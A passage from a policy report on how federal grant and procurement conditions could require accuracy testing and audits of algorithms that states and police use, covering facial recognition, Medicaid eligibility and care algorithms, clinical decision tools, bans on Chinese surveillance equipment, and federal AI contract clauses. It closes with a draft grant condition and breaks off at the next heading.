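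The cameras may not have made tenants much safer. *Surveillance Technology in Public Housing Over-surveils but Under-protects* (Carr, 2024) cites an Urban Institute finding that surveillance cameras made no statistical difference in deterring crime. Cameras can still help police solve crimes after they happen.

### Buying facial recognition with police grants

The JAG condition on facial recognition requires more of police than HUD required of housing authorities before 2023. Under the 2024 terms from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, a recipient's policy must ensure that the technology is used in an "appropriate and responsible manner", protect privacy and civil rights, and comply with the Constitution, including its limits on searches and its protection of free speech. The terms set no minimum accuracy and do not require a second person to review a match or a detective to find other evidence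 before an arrest.

A department can meet this condition cheaply by adapting the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Face Recognition Policy Development Template*, which is meant for state and local agencies. The template saves small departments from hiring a lawyer to draft a policy from scratch, but it also makes it easy to comply only on paper.

The Bureau of Justice Assistance handles body cameras more strictly than facial recognition. Its fiscal 2025 notice to states requires a recipient to certify that it has policies on camera use, data storage, privacy and training, and the Bureau withholds the money if the certificate is missing. It does not require a certificate from buyers of facial recognition, though doing so would at least let it identify them.

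A department could still avoid the rule by spending the grant on something else. For example, the Bureau of Justice Assistance (2026) awarded the Providence police $197,757 in July 2026 to acquire a police boat, and the condition would not cover face-search software the department bought from its own budget.

| Condition | What it restricts | How officials can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
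| Part 23 | Whom police enter in an intelligence database, and who sees the entry | An audit plan and the files behind each entry | Mugshots, raw data and systems without crime-control money |
| HUD's safety grant | Buying facial recognition with that grant | Spending records | Older cameras and purchases with other money |
| JAG's facial recognition term | Buying it without a policy | Asking for the policy | Whether officers follow the policy, and purchases with other money |

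Homeland security grants are a much larger source of money. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* offers $1.064 billion and makes support for fusion centers one of five priorities. Its general list of forbidden equipment includes weapons such as firearms and grenade launchers, but not facial recognition. FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual*, in an edition posted by the city of Santa Ana, California, encourages agencies to evaluate and use facial recognition and other new tools when they analyze threats. It calls for privacy and civil rights protections alongside these tools.

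The same DHS notice contains the election terms that a federal judge has since blocked. Under those terms, FEMA would withhold 20 percent of a state's award until the department verified the state's proof of compliance. Withholding money this way would also suit a testing rule, if Congress authorized it.

### What the federal accuracy tests measure

NIST has tested facial recognition software for more than two decades. Developers submit their software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that the developers cannot see. NIST publishes the error rates but does not approve products for police use.

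When police search for a face, the software compares one image, called the probe, with every photo in a database and gives each photo a similarity score. NIST counts two kinds of error. A false negative occurs when the person is in the database but the software fails to return their photo. A false positive occurs when the person is not in the database but the software returns someone else's photo with a score above a set threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so an accuracy figure means little without the threshold.

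Searching a larger database also tends to produce more false matches. If software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a search of one million photos would produce one false match on average, and a search of 12 million would produce about 12. That is why NIST tests searches of large databases separately from one-to-one comparisons, such as checking a traveler against a passport photo.

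NIST also measures errors by race, sex and age. In 2019 it found that many programs made false matches in one-to-one comparisons 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The gap varied greatly between programs, and the software has improved since, so a department would need the results for the exact version it uses.

The best facial recognition programs now find the right person in well over 99 percent of searches of large, good-quality mugshot collections. Police often search with worse pictures, such as a frame from a store camera that shows a face from above. They may also look at the closest matches however low their similarity scores, because a weak lead can still be useful.

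A rough example shows why that choice matters. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit is in the database in half of them. The software ranks the culprit first in 99 percent of those 500 searches, or 495. In the other 500, it still ranks someone first, and that person is always innocent. The top-ranked face is therefore wrong in 505 of the 1,000 searches, even though the software is 99 percent accurate when the culprit is in the database.

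In 2019 Detroit police said they used facial recognition only to investigate violent crimes and did not arrest anyone based solely on a match (Security Today, 2019). In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. Software had matched blurry security video to his driver's license photo, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a photo lineup. The police could say they had more than a match, but his photo was in the lineup because of the match. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed not to arrest people based solely on a lineup that directly follows a face search.

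Software with a better NIST score might have spared Williams by producing a different lead, but whatever its score, it could not have made that lineup independent evidence. A grant condition would have to cover both the software and how police confirm a match.

### Proposals to tie grants to testing

In January 2024 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended that federal grants for police facial recognition require recipients to meet technical, procedural and disclosure standards. The recommendation does not bind the Justice Department, and the Justice Assistance Grant (JAG) condition still requires only that recipients have a policy.

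The Facial Recognition Act would go further. It would require annual NIST testing of the software police use and bar systems that were not accurate enough overall or across racial and other groups. Independent testers would also examine each system in operation, including how human reviewers affect its accuracy, which would cover much of what NIST's benchmark leaves out. Agencies would have to undergo regular audits and stop using the technology if they failed.

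The 2025 version on congress.wiki would also make agencies remove certain people's arrest photos from face-search databases every six months. Earlier versions covered people whom courts had acquitted, among others. Removing the photos would keep people with no convictions from turning up in later searches, however accurate the software was. The bill, H.R. 4695 in the House, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

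The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would stop most federal use of the technology until Congress passed a law permitting it. It would also deny Byrne JAG money to any state or local government that had not adopted a substantially similar ban. Sponsors introduced it in 2020, 2021 and 2023, and each version expired without a vote.

The moratorium is a policy condition because it would govern software that a city bought with its own money. Its penalty would be far larger than the 5 percent penalty for breaking the prison rape standards. Texas, for example, could lose all $16.5 million of its fiscal 2026 award. Courts have not found the loss of a year's JAG money coercive, so the bill would probably survive a challenge on that ground. As with the drinking age condition, officials could check compliance by reading a state's law or a city's policy. But a large city that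 valued its face searches more than its grant could give up the money.

Police departments argue that face searches are worth keeping. The New York Police Department counted 9,850 requests for them in 2019, which produced 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murder cases. These numbers show that detectives use the tool often, but not how many matches were correct or how many cases the police would have solved anyway. An audit that followed a sample of matches to the end of each case would help answer both questions, and might support the police argument.

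Cost is a stronger objection, especially for small departments. An annual test that took an outside tester 20 days at $650 a day would cost a department $13,000, or 16 percent of the average local JAG award. NIST's benchmark would not add to the department's bill, because the developer submits the software. Small departments often search a state or county system, so one operational test could cover the software for all the departments sharing it. Each department would still need someone to check how its own detectives handled the results.

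## Medicaid systems and clinical algorithms: approval before payment and duties on recipients

Byrne JAG awards are too small to pay for much testing, and the Justice Department usually learns what a police department did with the money only afterwards. Medicaid has far more money, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that oversees the program, must approve a state's plan before paying up to 90 percent of the cost of building the state's Medicaid computer systems. HHS also enforces a civil rights rule that requires hospitals, insurers and state agencies that take its money to look for discrimination in the tools that guide patient care. Both the approval requirement and the civil rights rule can apply to algorithms that states already use, but neither requires anyone to measure how often an algorithm is wrong.

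### Ninety percent, with approval first

The federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of designing, developing or installing a system that processes Medicaid claims, and 75 percent of the cost of running one that HHS has approved, according to *Medicaid Management Information System*, a page on the federal Medicaid website. It pays 50 percent of most other administrative costs. For a system that costs $100 million to develop, the higher rate cuts the state's bill from $50 million to $10 million. A state that dislikes the terms can take the ordinary rate, so the offer is closer to the new money Roberts approved in *NFIB* than to the threat he struck down.

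The higher rates also cover the software that decides who qualifies for Medicaid, and a mistake in that software can leave someone without coverage. HHS stopped paying these rates for eligibility systems in 1989 (Federal Register, 2011) and restored them in 2011, after the Affordable Care Act changed who was eligible.

The state sends CMS an advance planning document describing its needs, the alternatives it considered, the schedule and the budget. States usually file one for the planning stage and another for the building stage, and update them every year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the 90 percent rate applies "only if" CMS has approved the document before the state spends the money. CMS must also find that the system is likely to make Medicaid's administration more efficient, economical and effective. Other conditions cover technical standards, accurate and timely processing,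 and the reuse of software between states. The state owns any software it builds at the 90 percent rate, and HHS may use that software for government purposes.

Since 2022 CMS has certified these systems one module at a time, mainly by their outcomes. CMS sets some of the outcomes, the state proposes others to match its own goals, and each has a measure. For a claims module, the outcome might be prompt payment, measured by the share of complete claims that the state pays within 30 days. CMS reviews the module before launch and again after it has run for about six months, when the state can supply data from real use. The state then keeps reporting the measures.

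If a project departs from its approved plan, CMS can refuse to pay for it. If a working system later stops meeting the conditions, CMS can cut the federal share of running the faulty parts from 75 to 50 percent. For a system that costs $20 million a year to run, the cut would double the state's bill from $5 million to $10 million. The extra $5 million is about six times what Texas would lose from a 5 percent JAG penalty. But CMS has a reason to hesitate, much as the Justice Department does over deaths in custody, because the cut would take money from a system that needs repair.

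### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas uses Medicaid money to pay for aides who help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and eating. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to make that decision. A nurse still asked the assessment questions, but software used the answers to sort people into categories called Resource Utilization Groups, which determined their hours.

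Marshall (2016), the federal judge in one of the resulting lawsuits, described how the state cut the hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease. In a separate state case, the plaintiffs said the switch had reduced their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would leave someone who had 40 hours of help a week with about 23.

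Patients and their legal aid lawyers found the problem, not a federal reviewer. The litigation showed that the vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes-related problems. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly reduced people's hours of care. No one could have detected either fault from a letter announcing fewer hours.

In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that temporarily stopped the cuts. The patients' strongest argument was that the state had not properly told the public about the new rule before adopting it, and a trial judge struck the rule down on that ground in May 2018. The courts did not decide whether the algorithm allotted the right number of hours.

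That left Arkansas free to try another algorithm. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers who fought the first algorithm, reports that the next system was simpler but found 30 percent of people in the program ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. The lawyers say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

Federal money paid for most of this care, and CMS had to approve the program's general design. It is unclear whether a planning document ever covered the software itself. Even if one had, CMS's measures would probably have missed the problem, because they mostly track whether a system does its job on time. An algorithm that gave every patient too few hours could get a perfect score by finishing every assessment by the deadline.

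Before the switch, the state could have cheaply tested the algorithm against the hours nurses had already set for a few hundred people. A 43 percent drop would have been obvious. The drop alone would not have proved the algorithm wrong, since the state argued that nurses were inconsistent and some may have been too generous. But the state would have had to explain it, and someone checking why a man with cerebral palsy would lose so many hours might have found the coding error.

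### What the conditions say about AI

As of February 2026, the Medicaid systems regulation set no conditions on AI. CMS could still ask for a test like the one Arkansas skipped, because Congress limited the 90 percent rate to systems that the Secretary of HHS determines are likely to improve Medicaid's administration. A system that wrongly cuts people's care does not obviously meet that standard. This limit gives CMS much firmer authority than the Justice Department has over JAG.

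In April 2024, HHS published a plan advising state, local, tribal and territorial governments that use automated systems to run public benefit programs. HHS (2024) tied the plan to M-24-10, OMB's memo on federal agencies' own AI. The plan explained how the memo's approach to risk would apply to benefits and listed subjects on which HHS might issue more guidance. Because the plan was only advice, states did not risk losing funding if they ignored it.

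President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the 2024 plan in January 2025, and HHS (2025) based its new compliance plan on the replacement memo, M-25-21, which also exempts grants. In December 2025, HHS released a department-wide AI strategy that Healthcare Dive described as "internally focused to start". HHS does not appear to have announced whether the 2024 plan is still in effect.

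Some recipients of this advice wanted more of it. In 2025 APHSA, the association of state and local human services agencies, complained that each federal agency was issuing its own AI directives, and asked for a single approach. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reported that the health sector wanted HHS to help it evaluate AI tools.

### A duty on everyone who takes federal health money

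Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health program that receives federal money. A 2024 HHS rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this ban to algorithms. The rule covers hospitals, clinics and insurers that take HHS money, and all operations of a state Medicaid program. Applicants for HHS money must sign an assurance that they will comply.

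According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, the rule applies to "patient care decision support tools", which are any automated or non-automated tools an organization uses to support clinical decisions, including paper flowcharts for emergency triage and machine-learning models. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm guide, explains that the definition includes tools that recommend care or determine eligibility but excludes those for scheduling, medical coding, staffing and supplies. The rule would probably have covered Arkansas's algorithm, which used a health assessment to determine an amount of care.

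Organizations have three duties:

- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools. This took effect on July 5, 2024.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. This took effect on May 1, 2025.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This also took effect on May 1, 2025.

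Limiting the search to tools with those inputs leaves a large gap. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used tool for choosing patients who needed extra help understated how sick Black patients were. The tool used predicted costs to measure illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions. Race was not an input, so a hospital would not have had to list the tool, although the general ban might still apply.

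The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained "reasonable efforts" in a letter of January 10, 2025, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. To identify risky tools, a hospital might read the medical literature, keep a register of its AI or ask vendors which inputs their products use. The office would judge each case separately. It would expect more from a large hospital with an IT department than from a small clinic, and would consider what was publicly known about a tool, whether the hospital had altered it and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools.

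The letter's clearest example is an equation that gives a different estimate of kidney function if the doctor marks the patient as Black. The adjustment has led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. A hospital could switch to a newer equation without race, or make sure Black patients get the referrals they would otherwise have had. To reduce risk in other tools, it could let staff override them, audit their results in real use or tell patients about them.

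All of these steps are suggestions. A hospital need not measure a tool's error rates, hire an outside auditor, publish anything or check again after a vendor's update, and McDermott notes that the office never said how often to assess a tool. This flexibility spares small clinics work they could not afford. But hospitals can't be sure they have done enough, and the office would have trouble proving that a hospital had done too little.

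Some hospitals use data on patients' circumstances to direct extra help to people who need it. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, an analysis of law on such data, reports that some hospitals commenting on the rule feared it might discourage that work.

### Enforcement and the rule's status in 2026

The HHS Office for Civil Rights enforces the rule by investigating complaints and reviewing compliance. If it finds discrimination, it can require the organization to undo the effects, including for people who have left the program or would have been in it without the discrimination. If an organization won't supply information, the office can begin proceedings to suspend or end its funding. HHS must offer a hearing before it ends funding, and it rarely does so because a hospital that lost Medicare and Medicaid funding might have to close. Patients can also sue, though the Supreme Court ruled in 2022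 that they can't recover damages for emotional distress under this law.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The algorithm provision was not among them, and according to the Federal Register (2026) notice of the decision, the rest of the rule "remain[s] in force".

A later change may matter more. On July 23, 2026, HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI, the 1964 ban on race discrimination in federally funded programs. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and pushed hospitals and state agencies to sort people by race "to satisfy a statistic". It will now treat statistical gaps only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination.

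LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, so HHS could read the algorithm rule as covering only intentional race discrimination too. The kidney equation would still be a problem because it explicitly treats patients differently by race. The 2025 letter's other example of a risky tool was the pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that can overestimate the blood oxygen of patients with darker skin. It measures everyone the same way, so an intent test would probably excuse a hospital that relied on it. Most clinical AI that works worse for one racial group is more like the oximeter. People with disabilities may have a stronger claim because their protection comes from a different law.

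There is little sign that the office is enforcing the algorithm rule. Shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology noted that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and was reorganizing, which made its intentions unclear. None of the press releases that HHS listed for the office between April 30 and July 29, 2026 announced a case about a decision tool. They covered subjects such as ransomware, web accessibility, religious freedom and Title VI. The office may have settled complaints without announcing them.

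### What hospitals did

Hospitals were already testing more of their AI before the duty to look for discrimination took effect. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the HHS office for health information technology (ONC), reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 74 percent had evaluated at least some models for bias, about the same as the year before, but the share that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 44 to 57 percent.

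The 2024 survey ran from April to September, before the duty began in May 2025, so the increase can't be a response to the duty taking effect, though some hospitals may have been preparing for it. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and they reported on their own testing. One in five users of predictive AI did not know whether their hospital had tested for bias.

A University of Minnesota School of Public Health study of the 2023 survey covered 2,425 hospitals. Those with high operating margins, and those in larger health systems, were more likely to test models on their own data, Healthcare Dive reported. Independent hospitals also use less AI (37 percent, against 86 percent of those in systems). A duty that expects less of small hospitals may leave these differences in place. No comparable survey appears to cover state Medicaid agencies, so there is no good evidence of how they responded.

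Hospitals may soon find it harder to learn about the AI they buy. Since the start of 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to supply details of how a predictive tool was built and tested, a list of 31 items by the count in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, still a proposal in August 2026, would drop this "model card" requirement to reduce costs for developers and providers. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label in a letter about the proposal. Without the card, a hospital could still ask the vendor which inputs a tool uses, as the 2025 letter suggests, but it would depend on its contract to get an answer.

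### Checking before and checking after

The two levers differ most in when federal officials get involved:

| | Medicaid systems funding | Section 1557 rule |
|---|---|---|
| When officials look | Before the state spends, before launch and during operation | Usually after a complaint |
| Who holds the evidence | The state, which must send CMS its plans and measures | The hospital or state agency, and often the vendor |
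| What officials can do after a failure | Refuse certification or pay a lower rate | Require help for those harmed, or start to cut off funds |
| What it does not reach | Tools a state buys without the higher rate | Tools outside clinical decisions, and errors that fall equally on everyone |

In Arkansas, people lost hours of daily care while their lawyers fought in court. CMS could have prevented that by asking for a comparison with nurses' decisions before launch. If a bad algorithm got through, a lower payment rate would not help a patient who had already gone a year without enough care. The Office for Civil Rights could require the state to make up for the harm, but only if it found discrimination. It might find discrimination where software undercounted cerebral palsy, but would struggle to if the algorithm gave everyone too little care.

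CMS could add an AI test to its planning documents without a new law, and the 90 percent federal match would give states a strong reason to accept it. But software that allots home-care hours can cost very little compared with a claims system, so a state could avoid the test by leaving the software out of its plan and paying more of the cost itself.

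## Huawei equipment and federal AI contracts: purchasing rules that reach states

CMS can examine software only if a state puts it in a plan. A purchasing rule applies later, when a state or city signs a contract or pays an invoice. Since August 2020, federal rules have barred states, cities and police departments from spending federal grants on phone or camera equipment from Huawei, Hikvision and certain other Chinese companies. Federal rules for buying AI include a right to test it on data the vendor has never seen, but so far they cover only federal agencies' own contracts.

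### The ban on Chinese equipment

Congress wrote the ban on Huawei equipment into Section 889 of the 2019 defense act because it feared the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy. One part stops federal agencies from buying the equipment, another stops them from hiring companies that use it, and a third covers grants and loans.

OMB put the third part into the Uniform Guidance as 2 CFR 200.216. Under eCFR's *Prohibition on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment or services*, a recipient may not use grant money to buy banned equipment or to sign, extend or renew a contract for it. The rule bars Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment for any purpose. It bars equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua for purposes such as public safety and guarding government buildings, which covers nearly anything police would buy. The Secretary of Defense can add companies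 that he reasonably believes have ties to certain foreign governments. The ban also covers any system that uses such equipment as a "substantial or essential component".

Companies with federal contracts face a stricter rule than grant recipients. Taft's *Impact of Section 889's Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Equipment Prohibitions*, a law firm's guide, explains that recipients may keep using the equipment as long as they don't buy it with grant money. A city can therefore keep its old Hikvision cameras. Inside Government Contracts' *New Section 889 Restrictions Included in Updated Uniform Guidance Regulations* (2020) noted that OMB's introduction to the rule suggested a broader ban, but that the rule's text did not appear to stop purchases with other money. The camera industry had pressed for changes, and the Security Industry Association's *Here's What NDAA Section 889 Really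 Means for Federal Grants* (2020) reported that OMB revised its draft after hearing from the association and others.

HHS closes part of the gap with its standard award term, in AHRQ's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunication and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment*, which also covers the money a recipient must add to a project from its own budget.

### How recipients check their suppliers

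By accepting the grant, a recipient certifies that it will obey the ban. It makes no later certification except the usual ones with its payment requests and financial reports. The Office of Federal Assistance's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2024), a factsheet on the Maritime Administration's website, tells recipients to develop written policies and procedures.

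A careful purchasing officer would ask the supplier to state in writing who made each device and its main components. She could also look the supplier up in SAM.gov, where federal contractors must state whether they sell or use banned equipment. But a supplier that sells only to cities may never have made such a statement, since the federal government does not require one from grant recipients' suppliers.

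If an auditor finds a banned purchase, the grant can't pay for it. A police department that spent $20,000 of JAG money on Dahua cameras would have to cover the $20,000 itself. Unless the Justice Department added a further penalty, the police would be no worse off than if they had used their own money.

Auditors rarely cite the rule. ProcurementExpress' *2 CFR 200 § 200.216*, an index of audit findings, lists only six, including one against the Greater Roanoke Transit Company for the year ending June 2024. Some of the six may not involve a banned purchase, because an auditor could also cite a recipient for having no written procedures. Some banned purchases may also go uncited, because an auditor who reads only invoices would miss a Dahua camera sold under another company's name.

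### Governments that bought it anyway

Many local governments have bought the equipment legally. In 2021 TechCrunch reported that at least 100 counties, cities and towns had bought Chinese surveillance systems from makers on the federal list. Any that paid with local money broke no federal rule.

Federal buyers have had trouble too. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs shared contracts, called schedules, that let agencies order at prices GSA has already negotiated. In 2023 its inspector general found that vendors had offered banned telecommunications equipment on the schedules. GSA had relied too heavily on the vendors' own statements and had no process for warning agencies that had bought the equipment.

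Relabeled products are harder to detect. In 2019 federal prosecutors charged Aventura Technologies, a New York company, with selling Chinese-made surveillance equipment to the military and other agencies as American-made. Hikvision and Dahua have also supplied cameras that other companies sell under their own names. The ban applies to those cameras, but a purchasing officer who checks only the brand will not recognize them as banned.

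### A list of makers and a performance standard

A ban on named manufacturers is much easier to apply than a performance standard. A purchasing officer checks the manufacturer against a list, and two officers with the same facts should reach the same answer. To apply an accuracy standard for face-matching software, someone has to choose the test photographs, the error rate that counts as a failure and the person who runs the test. A camera's manufacturer also stays the same after delivery, but the model behind a software product can change.

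The ban is easy to apply partly because it depends on who made the equipment rather than how it performs. It allows an American camera with poor face-matching software but bars a harmless Hikvision one. A testing rule could keep some of that simplicity if an expert office tested products and published a list of the versions that passed. A police department would then only have to check the list. JAG recipients already choose drones this way, from models the Defense Department has cleared.

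### What federal agencies must put in AI contracts

The federal government has gone beyond lists for its own purchases. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, is the purchasing companion to M-25-21, the memo on how agencies use AI. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

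Agencies must test a product before buying it, as far as practicable. The contract must let the agency keep evaluating it, for instance every quarter. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use its own data. That data should resemble the data in actual use, and the vendor should not be able to see it. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must watch closely and demand results detailed enough for others to reproduce, if practicable.

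Testing on realistic data that the vendor hasn't seen makes it harder for the vendor to tune its product to the test or to earn a good score on unusually clear photographs. But M-25-22 encourages, and does not require, agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version. It also protects only an agency's right to share test results internally, so a city considering the same product may never see them.

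In December 2025 OMB added a memo on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) carries out President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and requires vendors' models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, materials for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary "card" describing the model, system or data.

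Agencies can also ask for the vendor's bias tests and methods, and about any change made to comply with non-federal government rules. Read literally, that includes changes made to satisfy a state AI law. Agencies should treat the requirements as material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

M-26-04 relies more on documents than on tests. Hickok (2026) criticized OMB in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only "to the extent practicable".

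GSA's new contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, is firmer in some respects. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less accurate. After industry complaints, GSA dropped most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and instead asked for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy.

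According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. The contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. But the clause covers only language models and products built on them, so a federal agency buying face-matching software would have to get its testing rights from M-25-22.

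### How the terms could reach a state

None of these rules apply to state purchases. OMB's memos instruct federal agencies, and GSA's clause binds companies that sell to them. A police department that buys the same chatbot signs its own contract, often on the vendor's standard terms.

Grant purchasing rules are the most direct way to change that. The Uniform Guidance generally lets states follow their own procedures when they spend grant money, while cities must meet federal minimums on matters like competition. Both must include certain federal clauses in their contracts. If OMB added a testing clause, the vendor would have to give the department access for testing, which a grant condition alone can't achieve. OMB would probably need backing from Congress, as it had for the Huawei rule, and the clause would not cover software that a city bought with local money.

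Federal terms could reach some of those local purchases through GSA's schedules, from which states and cities may order information technology and security equipment under the Cooperative Purchasing program. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that GSA intended its June draft for government-wide contracts, including the schedules, and Wiley reported that GSA planned to add the final clause to them on November 6, 2026. A city that orders from a schedule might therefore get the clause too, but it is less clear that the city could use it, because the clause gives the testing rights to "the Government". A cautious city would write into its order that it has the same rights.

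States also buy together without the federal government. Through NASPO ValuePoint, a purchasing cooperative, one state runs the bidding and others join the resulting contract. If the lead state negotiated a right to test the AI systems, the others could get it without bargaining.

Finally, a vendor may offer all its customers the information it must give federal ones. Once a company has written a model card for a federal agency, or a warning that an update has made the model less accurate, sending it to a city costs almost nothing. But the company has no duty to share either, and the federal agency may use a different version of the product from the city's. A company that sells only to local police has no federal documents to share.

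### The terms cities wrote themselves

Cities have not waited for federal terms. When San José asked vendors about privacy and data use, they hesitated to answer, according to the city's *Government AI Coalition* page. Other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition, which has since grown to more than 600 public organizations. Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, reported that the city council had voted unanimously to make the coalition an independent nonprofit.

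The GovAI Coalition publishes free templates, including an AI policy, an incident response plan and an impact assessment form. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called two of them critical to reforming AI purchases: the AI FactSheet, which a vendor fills in before the sale, and the Vendor Agreement, a set of standard contract clauses. A city needs contract clauses to hold the vendor to its FactSheet answers.

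The best evidence of use concerns the FactSheet, a list of 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations have used it. The researchers interviewed 19 people who fill in or read FactSheets and reviewed 39 completed ones. Many answers lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that a buyer would need. Governments wanted to use the FactSheet to check risks, but vendors often treated it as marketing or a low-risk chore. The coalition's own review mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

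Vendors had reasons to be vague, including legal risk and the chance that competitors would read a public form. Kuehnert and colleagues still found FactSheets useful for starting a conversation, and recommended adding hands-on or third-party testing. The vendors they interviewed had at most 200 employees and mostly sold tools for office work and resident services. Police technology companies might answer differently, though they have the same reasons for caution.

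| | M-25-22 | GSA's clause | GovAI FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Federal agencies buying AI | Federal agencies buying language models | Any government that asks for it |
| Who tests | The agency, on its own data, or the vendor under supervision | The government, if it chooses | The vendor describes its own tests |
| Notice of harmful updates | Agencies should consider requiring it | Within seven days | Depends on the city's contract |
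| If the product fails | Depends on the contract | The government can suspend its use | Depends on the city's contract |

A city could copy the federal terms into its own contracts, since the memos are public, but it may lack the bargaining power to get vendors to accept them and the staff to use them. A right to test is of little use to a department with nobody who can run the test, so small cities would gain most from pooling their purchases and sharing an evaluator.

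### Auditors for six AI companies

State buyers may soon have external audits as another source of evidence. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls, with minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

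The companies promised to hire auditors but did not promise to show customers the findings. A state could make disclosure a condition of its purchases. It could ask who the auditor is, who pays the auditor, which model versions the auditor examined and against what standard. It could also ask for the report, or at least a summary of the problems the company has not fixed, and ask whether the company could edit the report. A large state, or several buying together, would have the best chance of getting answers.

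Even a good audit of this kind would leave out much of what a police department needs to know. The planned controls concern dangers such as models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The audit would not measure how often a report-writing tool adds details that are not in the body-camera audio. Police departments usually buy such tools from a company other than the model's developer. That company adds its own instructions and software to the model, so the department would need a test of the finished product. The main sellers of face-matching software to police are not among the six companies.

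## A worked example: a police grant that requires AI testing and audits

A grant condition could let a police chief find out whether the product her officers use works, which the audits planned for the six AI companies won't show. The draft below adds such a condition to Byrne JAG for software that identifies people or writes police reports. Congress would have to pass most of it, and the first version of its penalty is too weak.

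### The draft

A police department that accepts a JAG award, directly or through its state, would agree to these terms:

1. Covered uses. The condition covers software that compares a person's face, voice or other physical trait with stored records to suggest who the person is, and software that drafts any part of a police report. It applies whoever paid for the software, and also when another agency runs the search. It does not cover fingerprint or DNA systems, license-plate readers or plain dictation.
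2. Test before use. Police may not use a covered tool until an approved laboratory has tested the same version and published the results. For matching software, the results must show how often it suggests the wrong person, at the settings and image quality police actually use, for each race, sex and age group. For report-writing software, they must show how often a draft contains a statement that the recording does not support.
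3. Yearly audit. The department hires an outside auditor, who picks past searches and reports and checks whether officers confirmed each match with independent evidence and corrected each draft. The department publishes the audit.
4. Incident reports. Within 30 days of learning of it, the department reports any search, arrest or charge of the wrong person that followed a match. It also reports any false statement from a drafting tool that reached a prosecutor or a court.
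5. Penalty. A department that breaks any of these terms loses 10 percent of that year's award.

### What Congress would have to write

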